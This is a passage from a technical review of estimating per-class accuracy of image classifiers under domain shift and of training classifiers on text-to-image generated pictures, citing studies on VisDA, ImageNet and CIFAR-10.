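Combining two studies gives an estimate of the MCC network's average confidence when it misclassified cars and trucks. Jin and colleagues report a recall of 72% for cars and 37% for trucks, which implies about 2,900 misclassified cars and 3,500 misclassified trucks. Hu and colleagues report an accuracy of 78%, which implies about 12,200 mistakes in total, so cars and trucks would make up slightly more than half. The network's average confidence on all mistakes was at least 79%. Even if its confidence had been 100% on every other mistake, its average on misclassified cars and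 trucks would have been about 60%. The true figure is probably higher, because the network is unlikely to have had 100% confidence in all the other mistakes.

Low-confidence errors are therefore unlikely to explain most of the remaining confusion between cars and trucks, if the two training runs were similar. For trucks alone, the same argument gives a minimum of only 27%, which is too low to support a conclusion either way. The argument also doesn't apply to source-only networks, which Wang and colleagues found to be better calibrated on Office-Home and which may make more of their mistakes at low confidence.

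Errors on knives may be scattered, which would help explain why accuracy on knives recovered so well under adaptation. Because the VisDA photographs have labels, this would be easy to test directly by running a source-only network on them and recording the predicted class and confidence for every knife and truck.

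## Finding the failing classes without labelled photographs

Without labelled photographs, one can still run the network on unlabelled ones and record the class and confidence it gives each. Several methods use these records to estimate accuracy. The estimates can be good for overall accuracy but are much worse for single classes. They are least useful when the network confidently assigns photographs of one class to another, such as when it classifies trucks as cars.

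### Estimating overall accuracy

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the network's average confidence on the photographs. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) calls this estimate overly optimistic. For the MCC network in the previous section, it would have been about 95%, when the true accuracy was 78%.

The same paper proposes the *difference of confidences* (DoC). This method starts from accuracy on held-out source images and subtracts the fall in average confidence between source and target:

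$$\widehat{\text{acc}}_T=\text{acc}_S-(\text{conf}_S-\text{conf}_T)$$

If a network is right on 90% of source images, and its average confidence is 94% on them and 80% on the photographs, DoC subtracts the 14-point drop in confidence from the source accuracy and estimates 90 − 14 = 76%. The estimate is correct only if the network is as overconfident on the photographs as on the source images, here by four points, which is a poor assumption for VisDA. A network that classifies 99.9% of held-out renderings correctly can be overconfident on them by at most 0.1 points, so DoC would have barely lowered the 95% estimate.

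*Average thresholded confidence* (ATC), from Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, replaces the average with a count. It chooses a threshold $t$ so that the share of held-out source images with confidence above $t$ equals the accuracy on those images. The estimate for the target is the share of photographs above the same threshold:

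$$\widehat{\text{acc}}_T=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[\text{conf}(x_i)>t]$$

Suppose a network classifies 990 of 1,000 held-out renderings correctly, and 990 of the 1,000 have a confidence above 0.97. ATC then uses 0.97 as its threshold. If 700 of 1,000 photographs exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 70%. A photograph with a confidence of 0.95 counts as an error, so ATC can predict a large drop even when average confidence stays high. Garg and colleagues report estimates two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, on shifts that include image corruptions, newly collected versions of a dataset and unfamiliar subgroups within a class.

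### How a correct total can hide errors in the classes

ATC estimates how many photographs the network classified correctly, not which ones. The estimate is right if the number above the threshold matches the number classified correctly, so errors in different classes can cancel. In the table, which reuses the invented test set of 700 cars, 200 trucks and 100 knives, a hypothetical 775 photographs exceed the threshold. The table groups them by assigned class because the true classes are unknown in practice.

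| Assigned class | Photographs | Correct | Above threshold | True precision | Estimated precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 855 | 665 | 720 | 78% | 84% |
| Truck | 55 | 20 | 20 | 36% | 36% |
| Knife | 90 | 90 | 35 | 100% | 39% |
| All | 1,000 | 775 | 775 | 77.5% | 77.5% |

ATC's overall estimate is exactly right, but it counts 55 too many correct predictions for cars and 55 too few for knives. Someone using it to look for failing classes would therefore suspect knives almost as much as trucks.

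These are estimates of precision. Estimating recall means also estimating how many photographs of each class there are. If $\hat p_{ik}$ is the probability of class $k$ for photograph $i$, one estimate is

$$\hat R_k=\frac{\sum_{i:\,\hat y_i=k}\hat p_{ik}}{\sum_i \hat p_{ik}},$$

the expected number of correct predictions of class $k$ divided by the expected number of photographs in that class. Suppose the network is 99% confident in every prediction and divides the other 1% equally between the remaining two classes. The expected number of correct truck predictions is then 54.5, and the expected number of trucks is 59.2. The estimated recall is 92%, although the network recognises only 10% of the trucks. The other 180 trucks are in the car group, where the network gives each of them a truck probability of 0.5%.

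### Separate corrections for each class

A single correction for all classes works badly when the training data are unbalanced. Networks then tend to mistake rare classes for common ones, and seldom the reverse, so they are overconfident when predicting common classes and underconfident when predicting rare ones. In *Estimating Model Performance under Domain Shifts with Class-Specific Confidence Scores*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2022) therefore fitted a separate temperature, DoC correction or ATC threshold for each predicted class. The ATC threshold for trucks, for example, is set so that, among held-out source images the network labels "truck", the share scoring above it equals the share that really are trucks, which means that what they call class accuracy is precision.

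They tested two classification tasks. The first used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a training set whose largest class was 100 times the size of its smallest. The test images had 95 kinds of corruption. The second used photographs of skin lesions with seven diagnoses, tested on artificially altered images and on six datasets from other institutions. The table gives the average error of the estimated overall accuracy, in percentage points.

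| Test images | Average confidence | DoC | DoC by class | ATC | ATC by class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 31.3 | 10.8 | 9.4 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Skin lesions, altered | 12.3 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Skin lesions, other institutions | 20.1 | 15.3 | 14.7 | 7.1 | 5.8 |

Separate thresholds clearly helped on CIFAR-10. On the lesions from other institutions, they lowered ATC's error by 18%, a reduction the paper's abstract highlights, but the difference was not statistically significant. The estimates explained almost the same share of the variation in accuracy with separate thresholds (0.73) as without them (0.74).

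These errors are for overall accuracy. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, also measured errors for individual classes. Its tool, MOVAL, fits class-specific corrections to several kinds of confidence score and averages the results of three estimators. The group tested it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and skin lesions, with 197 shifts in all. Its estimates were off by an average of 3.1 points for overall accuracy, but 15.8 for the recall of a class and 24.1 for precision. The best existing methods were off by 4.9, 19.4 and 27.3 points. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, MOVAL's error for recall was lower, at 9.5 points.

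With an error of 16 points, one could still tell a class with 4% recall from one with 85%. But all of these shifts are milder than the shift from renderings to photographs, and the corrections depend on mistakes in the source data. The network makes almost no mistakes in any class on held-out VisDA renderings, so the truck correction would be based on correctly classified trucks and would contain no information about how the network confuses photographed trucks with cars.

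Converting precision into recall adds another error. For most of its confidence scores, MOVAL divides the probability left over after the predicted class equally among the other classes. If its precision estimates for every class in the invented example were perfect, it would correctly estimate that 190 of the 855 photographs labelled "car" show something else. But it would count them as 95 trucks and 95 knives, when they are 180 trucks and 10 knives. Its recall estimate would be 17% for trucks, not far from the true 10%, but 44% for knives, where the true figure is 90%.

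Li and colleagues write that accuracy on unlabelled images cannot be determined without assumptions about how confidence relates to correctness in the new domain. The same photographs and network outputs are compatible with different accuracies. They designed MOVAL for changes such as a new scanner or hospital. For more severe shifts, they recommend checking the estimates on a small labelled sample.

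### Estimating how common each class is

Another approach uses the number of photographs assigned to each class and ignores confidence. Lipton and colleagues described a method of this kind in 2018. It starts from a confusion matrix measured on held-out source images, where $C_{jk}$ is the share of images of class $k$ that the network assigns to class $j$. If $\pi_k$ is the unknown share of class $k$ among the photographs and $q_j$ is the share that the network assigns to class $j$, then

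$$q_j=\sum_k C_{jk}\,\pi_k,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi=C^{-1}q.$$

The method still works if the network makes many mistakes and is badly calibrated, provided the matrix has an inverse and the mistakes are equally common in source and target. The second condition, like the reweighting formula given earlier, depends on each class looking the same in source and target, so it fails for renderings and photographs.

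Suppose that on renderings the network labels 2% of cars as trucks and 4% of trucks as cars, and makes no other mistakes. On the 1,000 photographs in the invented test set, it assigns 855 to car, 55 to truck and 90 to knife. With $c$ cars and $t$ trucks, the equations are

$$0.98c+0.04t=855,\qquad 0.02c+0.96t=55,$$

which give 871 cars and 39 trucks, when there are really 700 cars and 200 trucks. The counts fit a target with 39 trucks and 96% recall just as well as one with 200 trucks and 10% recall. The method always chooses the first explanation, because it assumes that recall is the same on photographs as on renderings. A class that the network cannot recognise therefore looks like a rare class.

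Using these frequencies in the reweighting formula would make the predictions worse. If the renderings were equally divided among the three classes, the correction would make trucks 22 times less likely relative to cars. If the network gave a photograph of a truck 60% for truck, 35% for car and 5% for knife, the correction would change this to 7% for truck and 92% for car, and one of the few correctly classified trucks would be misclassified as a car.

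Sometimes the equations have an impossible solution, which shows that the assumption is wrong. If the network had assigned only 10 photographs to truck and 900 to car, the estimated number of trucks would be negative, because mislabelled cars alone should have produced about 18 truck predictions. But a plausible solution can still rest on a wrong assumption, as the estimate of 39 trucks did.

The counts are more useful to someone who already knows roughly how common each class is, such as from a traffic survey. The limit on recall from the section on adaptation then applies. If 20% of the photographs show trucks and the network labels only 5.5% of all the photographs as trucks, its recall for trucks is at most 5.5/20, or 27.5%. This identifies trucks as a failing class without labels or any assumption about how the photographs look. However, it can miss a failing class if the network labels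 enough other objects as that class to make up for the ones it missed.

### What a few labelled photographs add

Fifteen labelled photographs per class are enough to find the worst failures directly. If the network recognises 80% of a class, the chance that it gets seven or fewer of 15 right is about 0.4%. If it recognises 10%, the chance that it gets eight or more right is far smaller. The photographs must be a random sample of the class, so the truck sample can't come only from photographs the network classifies as trucks. If one photograph in ten shows a truck, finding 15 trucks means labelling about 150 photographs.

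The same photographs can also support *conformal prediction*, which gives each image a set of possible classes instead of a single answer. The method needs a score for how badly a class fits an image, such as one minus the probability that the network gives to that class. It computes the score of the true class for $m$ labelled photographs and takes the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(m+1)\rceil$-th smallest as a threshold. The prediction set for a new photograph contains every class whose score is no higher than the threshold. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the labelled ones, its set contains the true class with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.05$, this probability, called *coverage* in this literature, is at least 95%. (It is unrelated to coverage in the sense of how many real images have a similar synthetic image.)

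This guarantee is an average over all photographs. If 10% of them show trucks, the method could still reach 95% by including the right answer for only half of the trucks and for every other object. Guaranteeing accuracy for each class requires a separate threshold per class, and enough labelled photographs to set it. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) notes that a target of 90% requires at least nine photographs per class, and the same formula gives 19 for a target of 95%. With fewer photographs, no finite threshold is high enough, and every prediction set has to contain all the classes.

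In *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference*, Bashari, Lotan and colleagues (2025) use generated images to make up for the missing photographs. They tested their method, SPI, on 30 ImageNet classes with CLIP as the classifier. Each class had 15 real and 1,000 generated images for setting the threshold, and 500 real images for testing. For a coverage target of 95%, their formula sets the threshold for a class to the larger of the threshold calculated from the generated images and the highest score among the 15 real ones. A new photograph is equally likely to have any rank among the 16 scores, so the chance that it exceeds all 15 others is 1/16. Coverage is therefore at least 15/16, or 93.75%, however bad the generated images are.

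This guarantee holds for each true class. Bashari and colleagues also tested a version with 15 real images in total, drawn from all 30 classes, but its guarantee holds only on average.

The table gives coverage in per cent for six of the 30 classes, with a target of 95%. The columns for generated images alone leave out the 15 real images and use images from two generators, Stable Diffusion and FLUX. The last two columns are for SPI with Stable Diffusion images.

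| Class | Stable Diffusion alone | FLUX alone | SPI | Average set size with SPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admiral | 0.6 | 0.2 | 93.6 | 5.8 |
| Siberian husky | 56.7 | 61.1 | 94.1 | 4.2 |
| Jay | 80.4 | 31.7 | 93.7 | 7.4 |
| Papillon | 83.6 | 99.9 | 94.1 | 4.0 |
| Magpie | 93.6 | 94.0 | 95.7 | 3.1 |
| Lighter | 95.2 | 67.0 | 96.8 | 5.8 |

Generated images alone can fail completely for one class and work well for another. The generators may have drawn naval officers for "admiral", which is a butterfly in ImageNet. The failures also depend on the generator. Lighters are close to the target with Stable Diffusion but far below it with FLUX. SPI brings every class in the table to about 94% or more, with prediction sets of three to seven classes. Thresholds from the 15 real images alone would give sets containing all 30 classes.

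In *General Synthetic-Powered Inference*, Bashari, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe the FLUX pictures of Siberian huskies as visually high in quality, but coverage with those pictures alone was only about 60%. Their newer method, GESPI, builds one prediction set from the real images, another from the real and generated images together, and a third from the real images with a slightly lower coverage target, here 93%. It keeps the classes that are in the first set and in at least one of the other two. This ensures coverage of at least 93% for each class. The method also extends to other statistical problems, such as testing whether one model is better than another.

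Even a guarantee for each class is an average over every set of 15 photographs that someone might have collected, and an unlucky set can give much lower coverage. Bashari and colleagues saw coverage for magpies fall to 60% in some runs with thresholds from real images alone and the target lowered to 93%, while GESPI stayed close to 95%. If the generated images of a class are no help and the threshold is the highest of 15 real scores, the chance that coverage is below 80% is $0.8^{15}$, or 3.5%. With 30 such classes, about one would be expected to fall below 80% in any single application.

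A class can also have high coverage when the network fails to recognise it. If photographed trucks get truck probabilities as low as 0.1%, a threshold that covers them has to be low enough to include "truck" in the prediction sets for many cars as well. The guarantee would hold for both classes even if the network's top prediction were "car" for every truck.

The experiments used generated images only to set thresholds for CLIP, which had not been trained on them. A classifier trained on generated images would probably fit new images from the same generator better than it fits photographs. The threshold from the generated images would then be too low, and correcting it would depend mostly on the 15 real photographs.

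## Training images generated from text, and the classes generators get wrong

The images in VisDA-2017's truck class show trucks because someone chose 120 3D models of trucks to make them. From about 2022, researchers could fill a class much faster by giving its name to a text-to-image generator, making a thousand pictures, and labelling them all with that name. These labels are correct only if the pictures show what the dataset means by the name. For some classes, the pictures show a different object or no recognisable object.

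### Prompts and guidance

Most of this work uses Stable Diffusion, a generator that starts from random noise and removes it in steps, usually 50. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers that steer each step. The network estimates the noise twice per step, once with the prompt ($\epsilon_{\text{prompt}}$) and once without it ($\epsilon_{\varnothing}$), and combines the two:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_{\varnothing}+s\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}}-\epsilon_{\varnothing})$$

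The number $s$ is the *guidance scale*. At $s=1$ the generator uses only the estimate made with the prompt. Larger values exaggerate the difference the prompt makes, so the pictures match the words more closely but also look more alike. At the default of 7.5, the pictures look well lit, highly saturated and professionally composed (Marwood, Baluja and Alon, 2023, *Diversity and Diffusion*), whereas most photographs in ImageNet do not.

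The prompt can be the class name alone, the name with a dictionary definition, or a full caption. Captions usually make the pictures more varied, because each caption can put the object in a different setting.

### Synthetic copies of ImageNet

In *Fake it till you make it*, Sariyildiz, Alahari and colleagues (2022) replaced every training photograph in ImageNet with a generated picture of the same class. They did most of their tests on a random 100 of the 1,000 classes. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on only the generated pictures, although the generator had learned from a huge collection of photographs.

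The table gives overall accuracy in per cent on ImageNet's validation photographs, on sketches, and on artistic renditions such as paintings and cartoons. "Definition" means the class name followed by its definition in WordNet, the dictionary that ImageNet took its classes from.

| Classes | Training images | Guidance | Photographs | Sketches | Renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Real photographs | – | 87.4 | 39.1 | 58.4 |
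| 100 | Name | 7.5 | 43.1 | 29.9 | 51.7 |
| 100 | Definition | 7.5 | 47.9 | 24.7 | 41.2 |
| 100 | Name | 2 | 63.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 |
| 100 | Definition | 2 | 64.8 | 33.8 | 51.4 |
| 100 | Definition, 50 times as many | 2 | 73.3 | 42.0 | 59.4 |
| 1,000 | Real photographs | – | 76.1 | 24.1 | 36.2 |
| 1,000 | Definition | 7.5 | 26.2 | 9.5 | 15.9 |
| 1,000 | Definition | 2 | 42.9 | 16.6 | 26.3 |

Lowering the guidance scale raised accuracy on photographs by 17 to 20 points without extra computation. Generating 50 times as many images added only 8.5 points, and accuracy was still 14 points lower than with training on real photographs.

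On sketches and renditions of the 100 classes, classifiers trained on some of the generated sets were more accurate than the one trained on real images. The bare class name was the best prompt for these tests. Adding the definition raised accuracy by about a point on photographs but lowered it by 8 points on sketches and 13 on renditions. This is probably because bare names produced artistic images for some classes, which help a classifier recognize drawings but are less useful for photographs. For example, the prompt "pirate ship" produced illustrations, while adding the definition produced more natural-looking ships.

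With all 1,000 classes, classifiers trained on real photographs were also more accurate on sketches and renditions. This may depend on the generator and the number of pictures. In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) also used all 1,000 classes, and found that training on enough pictures from Google's Muse generator gave higher accuracy on both tests than training on real photographs. With Stable Diffusion, the advantage of synthetic pictures on these tests grew when they used 80 sentence templates written for CLIP, but accuracy on photographs was lower. Some of the templates describe a sketch or a cartoon, which probably explains both results.

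A classifier trained on generated pictures can learn good features and still assign images to the wrong classes. Sariyildiz and colleagues also kept the features learned from generated pictures fixed and trained a new final layer on labelled photographs. Their best network then reached 70.4% on the 1,000 classes, compared with the 42.9% in the table. Its features must therefore have separated most of the classes reasonably well. It had learned the boundaries between classes less well from the generated pictures.

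### Names with the wrong meaning

In ImageNet, "papillon" is a small dog, but the word is also French for butterfly, and Stable Diffusion produced butterflies when prompted with the bare name. Adding the parent category ("toy spaniel") or the definition to the prompt produced dogs. In a similar example from Marwood and colleagues, ImageNet's "drake" class contains ducks, but the generator produced images of the musician. The "admiral" class in the previous section may have the same problem.

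Other names have only one meaning, but the dataset's photographs show a narrower range of things than the name covers in ordinary language. ImageNet's "whiskey jug" photographs show clay jars with distinctive labels. A generator makes many kinds of whiskey jugs, all correct in ordinary English but most unlike the test photographs. A definition does not help, because the restriction comes from the photographs that ImageNet's builders happened to collect. A classifier trained on ImageNet learns the restriction without anyone noticing.

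Marwood and colleagues measured the effect of ambiguous class names. They generated 50 pictures for each of the 1,000 classes, using the WordNet names as prompts, and classified them with a ResNet trained on real photographs. They then manually inspected the 300 classes with the lowest accuracy. They judged ambiguity to be the only cause of failure in 105 of these, and changed each of those prompts as little as needed to make it clear.

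The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after this change, and for two later sets. The first column of results uses the ResNet trained on real photographs, which correctly classifies 80.8% of ImageNet's validation photographs. The other two columns use networks trained on the generated set.

| Generated set | Real-trained, tested on generated | Trained on generated, tested on photographs | Trained and tested on generated |
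|---|---|---|---|
| Original names, guidance 7.5 | 68.5 | 23.0 | 98.5 |
| 105 names clarified, guidance 7.5 | 72.2 | 26.3 | 98.8 |
| 105 names clarified, guidance 2.5 | 59.2 | 43.4 | 91.0 |
| Different prompt for every picture | 50.9 | 45.3 | 81.2 |

Clarifying the names seems to help only a little, but the averages cover 1,000 classes and only 105 of them changed. In the first column the network and the pictures of the other 895 classes stayed the same. The gain of 3.7 points therefore comes entirely from the 105 classes, whose accuracy must have risen by 3.7 × 1,000/105, or about 35 points on average. If the gain of 3.3 points on real photographs also came from those classes alone, their accuracy rose by about 31 points. (Retraining the network could have moved other classes too.)

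The review relied on a classifier trained on the photographs that the generated images are meant to replace. Without one, a person could still catch the butterfly images by looking at a few pictures from each class. The whiskey jug images would be harder to catch, because they look wrong only beside photographs from the target.

For the average class, accuracy depended more on the variety of the images than on their meaning. Lowering the guidance scale from 7.5 to 2.5 raised accuracy on photographs by 17 points, almost the same gain that Sariyildiz and colleagues got with 1,000 classes. Marwood and colleagues also measured the spread of each class's pictures, meaning how far they lie from their common centre in CLIP's feature space. Pictures made at 7.5 had 41% of the spread of ImageNet's photographs, and those made at 2.5 had 69%. Using a different prompt for every picture, with random words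 for size, position and style, raised the spread to 84% but accuracy by only two more points.

The last column helps explain the low accuracies. A network trained on the first set classified new pictures from the same generator almost perfectly, but only 23% of the photographs correctly. As with the VisDA renderings, testing on held-out synthetic images does not reveal poor accuracy on photographs.

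### Objects that the generator draws wrongly

Some prompts fail although their meaning is clear. Stable Diffusion's pictures for "hammer" mostly showed no coherent object, and its pictures for "nail" showed screws, nuts and bolts. Marwood and colleagues used CLIP, whose text encoder also guides Stable Diffusion, to find where each failure arises. CLIP maps text and pictures into the same space, so each picture can be assigned to the class whose prompt is nearest. This method correctly classifies 70% of ImageNet's photographs and 75% of the generated pictures.

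CLIP puts only 14% of the hammer photographs and 16% of the generated hammer pictures in the right class. Its representation of the prompt matches real hammers poorly, and the generator does not produce consistent pictures from it either. CLIP classifies 58% of the nail photographs and 84% of the pictures generated for "nail" as nails. The generated screws and bolts match CLIP's representation of "nail" better than photographs of nails do, so the generator has followed a faulty representation fairly closely.

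Fine-grained classes fail in another way, with images that show roughly the right kind of object but not the details that define the class. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (Geng, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Airbus A320, which has one engine under each wing and two sets of wheels at the rear. The generated A320s were recognisable as airliners but often had the wrong engines or wheels. These errors would not matter for a class called "aeroplane", but in a benchmark of 100 aircraft types they remove the details that distinguish one type from another.

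Species raise the same difficulty, and ImageNet contains many similar birds, dogs and mushrooms. If a generator draws the same generic brown bird for two species, a classifier trained on these pictures can only guess between the two. It might still score well on the classes that differ in overall shape.

### Loss and dataset size, class by class

Generated pictures are easy to make, so one response to low accuracy on a class is to generate more. To test how much this helps, Fan and colleagues trained classifiers on between 125,000 and 4 million generated pictures of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and tested them on ImageNet's validation photographs. They first tried 54 combinations of generator, prompt and guidance scale, with 1.3 million pictures each, about the size of ImageNet's training set.

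They scored each combination in two ways. For *recognizability*, they generated 50 pictures per class and classified them with a network trained on real photographs. The score is the F1 score averaged over classes, where

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

They measured *diversity* as the standard deviation of the images' features within each class, again averaged over classes. The table shows the trade-off for Stable Diffusion with captions as prompts.

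| Guidance | Recognizability | Diversity | Accuracy on photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 54.7 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 55.0 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 54.1 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 51.1 |
| 7.5 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 40.4 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 33.6 |

Raising the scale from 2 to 10 makes the pictures easier to recognise but lowers the accuracy of the classifier trained on them by 21 points. Adding definitions to the class names in the prompts involves the same trade-off. At a scale of 2, it raised recognizability slightly, from 0.60 to 0.62, but lowered diversity, and accuracy fell from 47.8% to 45.1%. Captions gave the best result, 55.0%, but a captioning model had written them from ImageNet's real training photographs ("Tench, a man holding a fish"), so the scenes in the best generated set came from the real one.

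As the number of pictures $D$ grew, the loss fell along a power law:

$$L_D\propto D^{-k},\qquad \log L_D=\log L_{D_0}-k\,(\log D-\log D_0),$$

with $D_0$ set to 1.3 million. The loss is the one that temperature scaling minimises, the average of $-\ln \hat p_y$, here on the validation photographs. On logarithmic axes the relationship is a straight line. Its slope gives $k$, which Fan and colleagues call *scaling ability*, and its height at 1.3 million pictures gives the starting performance. Beyond about 4 million pictures the line flattened. They suspected that the network had become too small for the data, and a larger one kept the line roughly straight up to 8 million.

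Halving the loss takes $2^{1/k}$ times as many pictures. With hypothetical values, that is four times as many if $k$ is 0.5 and 1,024 times as many if $k$ is 0.1. In every setting tested, $k$ was smaller for synthetic images than for real photographs, although good prompts and low guidance narrowed the difference.

Fan and colleagues then fitted the line separately for each of the 1,000 classes, with Stable Diffusion, captions and a guidance scale of 2. They plotted each class by its $k$ and its performance at 1.3 million pictures, and named three regions of the plot:

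- "Easy" classes start well and keep improving.
- "Scaling" classes start badly but improve quickly as pictures are added.
- "Poor" classes start badly and hardly improve.

Classes with high recognizability tended to have a high $k$, but diversity within a class had almost no correlation with $k$. The generated images for the Easy and Scaling classes were accurate and varied, while those for the Poor classes often did not show the right concept.

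This is consistent with the finding that too little diversity ruins a training set, because the two results compare different things. Raising the guidance scale reduces variety in all 1,000 classes. When the scale is fixed, the classes differ mainly in whether their pictures show the right object. Fan and colleagues add that diversity is a noisier measure for one class than for a whole dataset. It can also be high because some pictures show the wrong object. For example, a class whose pictures show half butterflies and half dogs is very diverse.

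Recognizability probably matters for scaling because it determines what each extra picture adds. Suppose one picture in five for "papillon" shows the dog. Increasing the sample from 1,000 pictures to 10,000 then adds 1,800 pictures of dogs to the original 200, and the class can improve even though most of its labels are wrong. If none of the pictures shows the dog, the extra 9,000 add only butterflies. The generator determines how a class looks, $p(x\mid y)$ in the notation of the first section, and a larger sample describes that distribution more precisely but doesn't correct it. A class with no correct pictures needs a better prompt, a different generator, or real photographs.

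In Scaling, some classes improved faster with generated images than with real ones and ended up performing better. This may be partly because they started out worse with generated images and so had more room to improve. The generator also learned from far more images than the roughly 1,300 per class in ImageNet, so it may add variety that ImageNet lacks for objects it draws well. The generated training sets could also grow to 4 million images, while ImageNet has only 1.3 million.

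A class's recall might also rise when the generator gets a similar class wrong. If the training images for one terrier breed are wrong, the classifier may assign photographs of that breed to a similar breed, and also assign more of the similar breed's ambiguous photographs correctly. This would raise the similar breed's recall, as may have happened with cars on VisDA's YouTube frames. Counting how often the classifier wrongly predicts each class would show whether this happens. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 photographs per class, so the fitted slope for any one class is uncertain.

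### Real images from the generator's own training data

Any information about the world in a generated picture must come from the generator's training data or the prompt. Geng and colleagues therefore asked whether searching the training data directly would work better. For each class, they compared images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5 with real images from its training set, LAION-2B, a public collection of two billion captioned web images. They selected real images whose captions contained the exact class name or that were similar to the class name in CLIP's feature space.

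The classifiers were CLIP models pretrained on LAION-2B, then fine-tuned on either retrieved or generated images for five tasks: ImageNet, textures, aircraft types, car models and flowers. The retrieved images gave equal or better results on all five. On ImageNet, cars and flowers, fine-tuning on generated images sometimes made CLIP worse at recognising the classes from their names.

Generated pictures improved accuracy most on aircraft. With a final layer trained on labelled photographs from the benchmark, CLIP got 64.9% right before fine-tuning, 68.7% after fine-tuning on 139,000 generated pictures, and 82.7% after fine-tuning on 139,000 retrieved images. It took 500,000 generated pictures to match the accuracy from 15,000 retrieved images, about 72%. When those two models classified by name alone, without the final layer trained on labelled photographs, the one fine-tuned on generated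 pictures got 28.9% right and the other 39.5%. As with the synthetic copies of ImageNet, the generated pictures had improved the model's features more than its ability to match aircraft to their names.

Generated pictures differ from photographs in fine texture and in what they show. To separate the two, Geng and colleagues added noise to the retrieved images and had Stable Diffusion remove it. This mostly preserved the content but added the generator's typical flaws, such as blurred edges. For aircraft, even a little of this processing lowered accuracy. For ImageNet, accuracy hardly changed until the noise reached half the maximum strength. At that strength the aircraft still had the right engines, and training on these images worked much better than training on fully generated ones. Flaws in texture and wrong content therefore each explain part of the gap.

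Retrieval does not solve the problem of ambiguous names. Searching captions for "papillon" will presumably find butterflies as well as dogs. Geng and colleagues kept only the 30% of images in each class that CLIP rated closest to the class name, for both generated and retrieved images. Such a filter removes pictures that lack the object, but it may keep the wrong ones if CLIP's representation of the class is wrong. For "nail", for example, it would probably keep many of the screws.

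### Frogs, trucks and ships

Paxton, Akagić and colleagues (2026), in *Data Safety*, give results by class for ten everyday classes. They compare three sets of 60,000 images each. One set, REAL, is CIFAR-10, whose photographs are only 32 pixels wide. Every test uses the same 10,000 of these photographs.

In *CIFAKE*, Bird and Lotfi (2023) used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to make CIFAKE1, a set for training detectors of generated images. They wrote prompts for each of the ten classes, generated pictures 512 pixels wide, and shrank them to 32 pixels.

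CIFAKE2, which is separate from the original CIFAKE, contains images made with a diffusion method called EDM. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022) tested EDM on CIFAR-10, with class labels as input, in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*. Paxton and colleagues probably used a generator of this kind, which would have learned from CIFAR-10 photographs and needed no text prompt. Classifiers trained on CIFAKE2 did almost as well as those trained on real photographs. If the generator was itself trained on CIFAR-10, this result is much less surprising and does not show that newer text-to-image generators have solved the problem.

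The table gives F1 scores on real photographs for two networks, MobileNetV2 and a vision transformer (ViT), trained on CIFAKE1 or on real photographs. Both networks started from ImageNet weights.

| Class | MobileNetV2, CIFAKE1 | MobileNetV2, real | ViT, CIFAKE1 | ViT, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Truck | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Automobile | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
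| Aeroplane | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Horse | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Bird | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Dog | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Deer | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Cat | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Frog | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.96 |

Networks trained on CIFAKE1 are least accurate on frogs, which networks trained on photographs classify easily. The confusion matrices show that all the networks mistook frogs for birds and cats. They also mistook cats and deer for birds, horses or dogs. They made relatively few errors on trucks and ships.

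Trucks were among the worst classes in VisDA but not here, possibly because of how the class is defined. CIFAR-10's truck class contains only large trucks, not pickups, and Bird and Lotfi prompted for fire engines, tankers, lorries and other heavy vehicles. The synthetic and real images therefore show similar kinds of truck, few of which look like cars.

It is less clear why frogs fail. The word is not ambiguous, and frogs are not an obscure subject. The prompts asked for European and tropical frogs, on the ground, on a tree or swimming, and for "wildlife photography". Deer and horses had the wildlife prompt too, but horses did much better. The generated frogs do look different from CIFAR-10's frogs. Paxton and colleagues measured the distance between the centres of the real and generated images of each class, using three feature extractors and two methods of reducing the features to two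 dimensions. With t-SNE, one of these methods, frogs had the largest distance and ships the smallest for all three extractors. Reducing features to two dimensions distorts distances, so this is only a rough guide, and it does not show how the images differ.

The small size of CIFAR-10's photographs may be part of the problem. Fan and colleagues trained CLIP models on 371 million captions, paired with either the original images or generated ones. On STL-10, a set of 96-pixel photographs, the model trained on generated images was 95.7% accurate and the model trained on originals was 97.0% accurate. On CIFAR-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with STL-10, their accuracies were 51.9% and 93.9%. Since the classes are nearly the same, most of the wider gap on CIFAR-10 must come from the photographs. Bird and Lotfi did shrink their generated images to CIFAR-10's size, but a shrunken wildlife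 portrait may still look unlike a CIFAR-10 photograph of a frog.

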